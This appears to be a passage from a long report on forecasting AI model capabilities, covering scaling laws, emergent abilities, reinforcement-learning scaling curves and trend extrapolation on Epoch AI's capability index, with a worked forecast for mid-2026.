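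The general formula also extrapolates poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A developer can do better by fitting a curve to its own smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted L = aCᵇ + c to their losses on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results. The actual loss fell on the curve, although the report doesn't give the size of the error.

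### From loss to task scores

A drop of 0.053 in loss raises the typical probability a model gives the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. We can't tell from that increase whether the model can now pass a bar exam.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also tried to predict one of its practical skills, measured by its pass rate on the short programming problems of HumanEval. The predictions were based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Pass rates on individual problems were erratic, and larger models did worse on some of them, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The predictions were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This is impressive over a thousandfold gap in compute, but the method can't forecast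 a skill that none of the small models has, because it relies on problems they sometimes solve.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict for a different reason, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 5%. A larger model might give them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a lower loss because it gives the right answer a higher probability, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability of every wrong option.

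Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. Epoch AI plotted scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against training compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Above it, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points on average, but predictions for single models can miss badly. GPT-4 scored 33%, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released a year later with about a sixteenth of the compute, scored 43%. The trend would have put GPT-4 about 14 points ahead instead of 10 behind. Newer models tend to beat older ones with the same compute because developers keep finding better data and methods.

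*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) allows each family of models its own rate of turning compute into ability. It notes that Owen (2024) extrapolated benchmark scores from a single compute curve for many families, despite their differences in efficiency. The method starts with the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three weighted averages of those scores capture about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captures nearly 80%. Within a family, the first average rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A logistic curve then converts the three averages into a predicted score on a harder task.

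To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the small Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The mean squared error was far lower than when they predicted from compute directly. They also published predictions in May 2024, and when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, the curves still fit. In another test, they predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent, on tasks that take many steps, from models that scored more than ten points lower.

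Ability on one kind of task predicts ability on another very well, which fits the finding that a single number explains most benchmark scores. This helps less with a model that doesn't exist yet, because it has no benchmark scores. Forecasters must instead estimate its ability from the trend relating training compute to ability in its model family, and a new training method can start a new trend.

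### What ten times the pretraining bought

GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, is the nearest thing to a public test of pretraining scale. It is not a pure one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes advances in both pretraining and post-training, the stages that follow it. But the model had no training in reasoning before it answered, and it was OpenAI's largest so far. Windows Report's *OpenAI released GPT-4.5, but it's not much of an upgrade from GPT-4o* reproduces the company's comparison with GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini, at its "high" setting:

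| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test compared. It improved a lot in factual recall, scoring 62.5% against GPT-4o's 38.2% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. On problems that benefit from working through steps, a much smaller reasoning model did far better than GPT-4.5.

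GPT-4.5's price made the comparison look worse. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) listed prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices and well above o1's $15 and $60. About six weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service. GPT-4.1 was far cheaper and scored 137.5 on the ECI, against GPT-4.5's 137.6.

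Many people concluded that pretraining had hit diminishing returns. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* argued that scaling was continuing, but that pretraining alone would clearly no longer bring the same breakthroughs as before.

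Others thought GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as a tenfold increase in compute should produce. tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, so that methods changed little between them. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the extrapolation. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gives much the same result. The three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were all trained on about 15 trillion tokens. From the smallest to the largest, compute rose about 50-fold and the ECI score rose from 115.4 to 129.0, or 8 points per tenfold rise in compute. GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points more than the first GPT-4o with four to 22 times the compute, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o is right, or 7 to 14 points per tenfold rise.

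The second reading is better supported as a claim about scaling, because GPT-4.5 did not fall below the curve. Some of its gain surely came from better methods, which would make the effect of scale alone smaller, but the comparison with GPT-4o limits this problem because OpenAI developed the two models only months apart. Returns may weaken at the top of the Llama range. Scores rose about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest model to the middle one and 5 from the middle one to the largest, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

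The pessimistic reading was right as a commercial judgment. When GPT-4.5 came out, o1 had already been available for ten weeks and scored 142.7, five points higher than GPT-4.5. A forecast based on pretraining compute would have been about right for GPT-4.5 but badly wrong about the best model of early 2025.

### Adding reinforcement learning and thinking time

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provide a clean measure of the effect of reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the pretraining of an existing model, V3. On the September 2026 version of the ECI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. At 8 points per tenfold rise in compute, that 6.6-point gain would have taken nearly seven times the pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero,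 an experimental sibling of R1, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

The saving in compute is smaller than it looks, because a reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. Letting it use even more raises its score, though by varying amounts. The Pro version scored less than half a point above the standard version for o3, 1.8 points above for GPT-5.2 and 3 points above for GPT-5.5. A compute forecast therefore has to state how long the model may reason before answering, so that readers know which score to check the forecast against.

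Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to look for one, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the pass rate R after compute C with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling (A and B are not the same as Hoffmann's). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B equal to 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours reaches 40% at 10,000 hours, 56% at 100,000 and just under 60% at a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points and the second adds 3.

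In the largest test, the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. Based on three repeated runs, the margin of error on the ceiling was about two percentage points. The ceiling depended on engineering details. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings, so researchers who rely on a short trial without fitting a curve can pick the wrong method.

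Those tests used problems of the same kind as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested other tasks. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and fitted its scores with both Khatri's formula and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which Meta had used for its Muse Spark model. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, so a developer could not have told from the early data which would better predict later scores. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics stayed nearer the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

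| Prediction | Rise in compute beyond the fitted data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times | Very close |
| GPT-4's HumanEval pass rate (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | Close, except on the easiest problems |
| Pass rate on held-out mathematics (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 times | Close |
| Scores on several kinds of task (Cheng and colleagues) | Almost 2 times | Close in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |

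The gap between the top and bottom rows is the main reason compute forecasts have become less useful. Gains from reinforcement learning also don't transfer to other tasks in a regular way. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model the same mathematics training, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. After training, the Qwen model used 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. On several mathematics tests it solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, success rose both at the first attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and with 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. How much a model gains depends partly on what it could already do occasionally, which forecasters can't tell from its training compute.

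### Whether the cheap gains have run out

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning with relatively little effect on total training compute while it was a small share of that total. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 4. Multiplying the 4 by ten raises the total from 104 to 140, an increase of about a third. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 500, more than three and a half times as much. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale this training tenfold every four months, and concluded that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year. The ceilings in Khatri's curves also suggest that gains from scaling reinforcement learning are limited, at least for a fixed model and set of problems.

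If that had already slowed overall progress, the top ECI score should have risen more slowly, but so far it hasn't. It rose at 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to GPT-5, and at 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat Fable 5's 162.5, although the trend line had reached 164.5 by then. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which brought the top score back to the trend line.

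This is weak evidence against the argument, because the year that Epoch AI allowed has only just ended. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning still produces large gains from little compute. Developers may have sustained the gains by using much more compute, as Epoch AI expected. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they divide training compute, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A slowdown is more likely to appear when total compute stops growing quickly than when reinforcement learning reaches a particular share of it.

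### What the method would have predicted for GPT-5

The whole procedure would have underestimated GPT-5. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150. A forecaster in 2023 who expected the usual hundredfold rise in compute, and already knew the later figure of 8 points per tenfold rise, would have predicted 142. Using the same figure, a forecaster with inside knowledge that compute would rise only threefold would have predicted 130. The better-informed forecaster would have done worse because the other's overestimate of compute made up for part of what reasoning training and better methods added.

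Compute forecasts work when the training methods stay the same. A developer scaling up its current methods tenfold can predict the loss almost exactly and average scores fairly well, which is very useful before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider forecasting the next release has a harder task because the methods will probably change. If OpenAI's training compute grows as fast as its spending, threefold a year, the same rule gives a gain of about 4 ECI points a year, or about 6 even if cheaper chips made the growth sixfold. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so most of the gain now comes from things that a forecast based on compute alone leaves out.

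## Predicting abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Compute predicts average scores fairly well, but a forecaster often wants to know about a specific ability that no current model has. Performance on some tasks has stayed at chance through several model sizes and then risen at the next, while the loss fell smoothly throughout. Part of this suddenness comes from how researchers score answers, and better measurement removes it. The rest seems to be real, and the available methods can predict it only shortly before it happens.

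### Thresholds in training compute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay at the level of guessing as training compute grows, then rise steeply. A forecaster who sees only the scores from before the rise has no upward trend to extrapolate.

One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score jumped with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOP.

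Another is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with broadly the same design and about five times as much compute, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

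These thresholds also vary between model families. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench suite, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed above chance, despite being smaller and using less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that differences in data and design may explain this. A threshold in FLOP is therefore a poor guide to models trained differently.

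### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
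|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 eliminates three wrong tokens per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 eliminates only one and a half but adds 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would get zero about nine times out of ten and would appear to have no ability.

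Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but GPT-3 models behaved much as the formula predicts. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting. It also disappeared when they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, because even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

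Each multiple-choice question has only one thing to get right, so the formula doesn't apply. But the grading has a cutoff, because a model gets no credit for raising the right option's probability until that option becomes the most likely. Multiple-choice grading and exact matching together accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench. Schaeffer's group also produced "emergent" abilities in small image models by choosing a suitable cutoff.

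The jumps still matter, because a program with 95% of its tokens right may not run, and its user cares whether it runs. The way to forecast them is to predict the smooth quantity first and then convert it into the score that matters. But the conversion magnifies errors. In the example, a forecaster who predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.90 when the truth is 0.95 will expect a score of 35% when the actual score is 60%.

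### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its scores on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four they rose above chance only after the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were the MMLU exam, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

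The group then tried smoother metrics on the two exams. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, started improving earlier, but this is misleading. Spreading probability evenly over four options gives a Brier score of 0.75, and complete confidence in a wrong option gives 2. Until a model scores below 0.75, improvement may only mean that the model is less confident in its wrong answers. Schaeffer's group had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, so some of that smooth progress may have been only a drop in confidence in wrong answers.

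The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that text, because losses on different text aren't comparable. But within one series of models, a developer that knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it.

Smaller experiments show how an ability can appear suddenly while the overall loss barely changes. The loss averages over enormous numbers of tokens, so a skill that affects few of them has little effect on it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers with a single token. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, several attention heads,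 the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use, began to select the right ones. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier copy, they recovered most of the gain.

Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Some of the smallest Pythia models learned the sequence task and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting values. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same split on MMLU. They reset the last layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, but it disappeared in a model three times as large. Much of the difference was in whether a copy had learned to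 answer in the required format, which is less impressive than learning the subject.

In another experiment, Zhao's group trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, even at the size where the most common result jumped from failure to success. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so nobody sees that gradual change. Forecasting the probability that the next model will have the ability would be more accurate than forecasting a size at which every model will have it.

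*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. This is the best reading of the evidence, and it is compatible with the work of Schaeffer's group, who never denied that real jumps could happen. But the clearest examples of real jumps come from models far smaller than GPT-4, so we still don't know how often they happen in frontier models.

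### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Fine-tuning a weaker model, or training it further on examples of one task, can give early warning of an ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning lets weaker models score above chance, and that with more examples, still weaker models do so.

They used saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, that were at or near chance on four benchmarks. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data and modelled the score on each benchmark as

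score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning. These predictions were checked against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had crossed the thresholds.

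All four predictions of the loss threshold were within 0.1 of the true value. The group also left out the stronger copies to measure how early it could have made a successful prediction. On MMLU, the first model to succeed had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model needed for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

If compute grows threefold a year, a fourfold lead gives about 15 months' warning. That would be useful, but the standard for success was loose. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes roughly eight times the compute, starting from 10²² FLOP. The conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA used different training data, but a prediction could evidently pass this test and still be far off in compute. Many of the group's errors were much smaller than 0.1.

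Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on. They warn that the method may not work for models trained differently, and that fine-tuning on one task may help less with agents, which must combine many skills. Both warnings apply to GPT-5, whose gains came largely from new training methods.

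### Counting rare successes

Another approach is to let a weak model try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues had models answer each question repeatedly until they got it right once or twice, or had made about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts estimates the success rate, and the method can detect rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

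To extrapolate, the group assumed that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

P = exp(−cN^−α)

Under this rule, −ln P shrinks by the same factor each time the model gets ten times larger. Suppose one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 200, so that −ln P falls from 11.5 to 5.3. The rule then predicts a success rate of about 9% for a model ten times larger again, and about 33% for the one after that. The first two models would probably both have scored zero on an ordinary test with 100 attempts.

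Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. They predicted a score of 5.987% on the programming problems of HumanEval, and the model scored 5.990%. Such a close match must be partly luck. In a second series of models, they predicted 4.40% on the same test and got 4.28%, and on a task of naming films from emojis they predicted 0.31% and got 0.26%. The largest model also used only about two and a half times as much compute as the next largest.

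The method had more trouble with eight tasks that required picking up a deliberately odd pattern from examples. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, so the rule would have underestimated larger models. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses far outnumber any rare real successes.

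Repeated sampling can also show what an existing model will do once it has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) took the queries most likely to produce a harmful answer in a small test and used them to forecast the risk in up to a thousand times as many queries. The method covers heavier use of the same model and can't predict what a successor will learn.

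Researchers can sometimes predict a skill from changes inside the network before it affects any score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The order in which the models formed an attention head that attends to the previous token almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to continue repeated patterns. The head typically formed about 15% of the training run before the skill appeared. But in an artificial language where the head was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the skill could not develop. Checking for other parts of the mechanism as well removed the false alarms, but this requires a detailed understanding of how the skill works, which nobody has for most of the abilities that forecasters care about.

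### Reasoning models and agents

Reinforcement learning can raise a near-zero score without making the model larger, so forecasters need to know whether the model could already succeed in rare attempts. Sometimes it could. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, so repeated sampling before the training would have revealed that it could solve them.

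*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. Most of the later gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. But early training also enabled it to solve some problems that the original model would not have solved in 1,024 attempts.

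A model that never succeeds at a task may still learn to do it with further training. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds, and Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, confirmed that training then stalls on a task of finding paths through a network. Several more elaborate training methods also failed, but adding easier problems eventually led the model to solve the hard ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) got past the same obstacle in programming by first giving credit for each test case that a program passed. The share of programs that passed every test was still below 1% when the researchers went back to rewarding only those programs. Success then rose sharply, and the final gain was nearly 100 percentage points, which an outsider who saw only the early scores would have had no reason to expect.

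The arithmetic of the ten-token answer also applies to the steps an agent takes. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show that small and even shrinking gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents' accuracy varies during a task and they can correct some mistakes. But an agent that fails almost every long task may be close to completing many of them, and its error rate per step is a better indication of this than its final score.

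### What to infer from a near-zero score

The best score in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, while the score for long-term memory storage was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody could have predicted from the low scores alone which would rise first.

When a model never succeeds at a task, how much a forecaster can infer depends on the number of attempts. As a rule of thumb, if a model fails all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hundred failures rule out rates above about 3%, which leaves plenty of room for a rapid rise, while a hundred thousand rule out rates above about 0.003%. If successive models get more of each answer right, or succeed more often over thousands of attempts, the forecaster can extend that trend, at least to a slightly larger model trained in the same way. If fine-tuning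 lifts a weak model above chance, a model with a few times the compute may well beat chance without it.

If none of these checks shows progress, the forecaster can say that the current model lacks the ability under the conditions of the test, but not that the next model will also lack it. The forecaster can then only guess when the ability will appear and how far the score will rise afterwards.

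## Forecasting the next model from the trend over time

A forecaster who knows nothing about a model's training compute can extend the trend in scores instead. The arithmetic is short:

forecast = current top score + rate × gap

The rate is how fast the top score has been rising, and the gap is the time until the next release. The past rate already includes the effects of larger budgets, better data and new training methods, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate each one separately, but must assume that together they will keep adding about as much per year as before. Most of the work is writing the question, choosing the rate and the gap, and judging how wrong the answer could be.

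### A question with a clear answer

"Will the next generation be a big jump?" has no clear answer even in hindsight, so forecasters who said yes and those who said no can both claim to be right. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, a large gain but close to the 15 or so points expected from 13 months of progress at 14 points a year. It scored only 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

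A usable question pins down each loose term in advance. For OpenAI's next whole-number model, it might look like this:

| To settle | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | "The next generation" | The first model OpenAI releases to the public under a name starting with "GPT-7", leaving out Pro and small versions |
| Compared with what | "Today's models" | GPT-6 Astra |
| Which scale | "Benchmarks" | The general ECI, with both scores from the same version |
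| How much | "A big jump" | At least 5 points more than 14 points a year would give over the time between the two releases |
| When | "Soon" | Release by 31 December 2027, scored in the first version of the index published at least 30 days later |
| If something fails | Nothing | Void if OpenAI releases no such model in time, if Epoch AI stops publishing the index, or if either model's 90% interval is wider than 10 points |

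Using one version of the index matters because scores change after release. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed it at 166 in late October. That two-point difference is about as large as the usual gain from one record-holder to the next. Epoch AI also replaced the index's statistical method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), and a change like that can shift many scores at once. The new method also allows direct comparisons between two models, which suits questions of this kind.

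The last row covers saturation. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours on its existing tasks unreliable, and in November it published figures from new tasks. Whoever wrote the question would have needed to specify the set of tasks and to treat any result beyond the reliable range as "more than 16 hours".

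If the test becomes unusable, voiding the question is better than resolving it as "no". Otherwise a forecaster who expects both a huge jump and an unusable test has to answer "no". Voiding is also better if the model is released late, and the release date deserves a separate question.

### The rate and the gap

The choice of rate can matter more than everything else in the forecast. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three doubling times for the time horizon, depending on the period. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, they lead to quite different places:

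| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 up to August | 135 days | 15 hours | 42 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 9 hours | 15 times |
| Long-run average | 210 days | 7.6 hours | 11 times |

A short window shows a real change sooner, but it contains few models, so one odd result can change the estimated rate a lot. A long window gives a steadier estimate but may average over periods when developers were doing different things. When METR (2026) combined its old estimates for the earliest models with its revised ones for the rest, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. A straight line fitted slightly less well than before, which is weak evidence that the rate had not been constant.

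A known change in how developers build models, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, is a good reason to start the window at that date. Trying many start dates and keeping the one that gives the neatest line is a bad idea. If two windows are defensible, the forecaster can give each some weight. Cotra did roughly this in a January 2026 forecast for the end of that year. The long-run rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent growth might be faster. The forecast gave a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

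New results can also justify a different rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 fit it.

The fast rates may not apply to every kind of work. Epoch AI found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. The slower rate is the safer starting point for forecasts about editing or management.

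The expected gain depends on which model counts as "next". At 14 points a year, the next model to take the top ECI score should gain about 2 points. OpenAI's next whole-number model should gain 15 points if it takes 13 months, as the last one did, and 34 if it takes 29. The same trend can therefore support a forecast of a large gain from the next whole-number model and a small one from the next release.

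A forecast of the top score on a fixed date should be slightly lower than the trend line. The line runs through each leading model's score on the day it took the lead, but the top score then stays flat until another model beats it. As a result, the top score on an average day is about one point below the line.

### A forecast for June 2026

Suppose it is 18 November 2025 and Google has just released Gemini 3 Pro, which has taken the top ECI score. We want to forecast the score of a record-setting model released 203 days (0.56 years) later, on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic in fact released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 in its data of 1 September 2026.

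Two candidate rates come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which estimated that the frontier rose 8.3 points a year before a speed-up in 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. A third comes from fitting a straight line to the scores of the eight reasoning models that set records up to and including Gemini 3 Pro.

| Rate | Points a year | Forecast | Claude Fable 5's actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
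| Before the speed-up | 8.3 | 157.7 | 162.5 | 4.8 too low |
| Line through eight record-holders | 12.6 | 160.1 | 162.5 | 2.4 too low |
| After the speed-up | 15.5 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 0.8 too low |

The fastest rate was nearly right, and a forecaster who ignored the speed-up would have missed more than half of the gain.

Other versions of the index put the November frontier at 154.0 and Fable 5 at about 161. From that starting score, the fastest rate gives a forecast of 162.6, which is 1.6 points too high instead of 0.8 too low, and the slowest gives 158.6. Mixing the starting score from one version with the result from another would make the forecast look almost perfect, at 162.6 against an actual score of 162.5.

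Even the matched comparison makes the method look better than it is. The September scores use benchmark results that nobody had in November 2025, and a real forecaster wouldn't have known the release date.

### From a number to a range

The forecast can go wrong because the rate changes, because individual models land above or below the trend, or because the release comes early or late. A rate of 14 points a year, midway between the two faster ones, gives a central forecast of 160.8. The typical size of each error, expressed as a standard deviation, is roughly:

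| Source of error | Assumption | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2 points a year, over 0.56 years | 1.1 points |
| Individual models | 1.2 points for the old model and 1.2 for the new one | 1.6 points |
| Release date | 2 months, at 14 points a year | 2.3 points |

The slope of the fitted line has a standard error of only 1.1 points a year, but using Epoch AI's faster rate changes the slope by 3, so 2 is a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. The eight record-holders typically fall 1.2 points from the line. That scatter counts twice because chance can affect both Gemini 3 Pro's score and its successor's. The two-month margin on the release date is a guess.

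If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined error for a known release date is √(1.1² + 1.6²), or about 2 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90% range of 158 to 164. Uncertainty about the date raises the combined error to about 3 points, which widens the range to 156 to 166 and raises the chance of a score of 165 or more from about 2% to about 9%. Fable 5's 162.5 falls inside both ranges, but one correct forecast is little evidence that the ranges were the right width.

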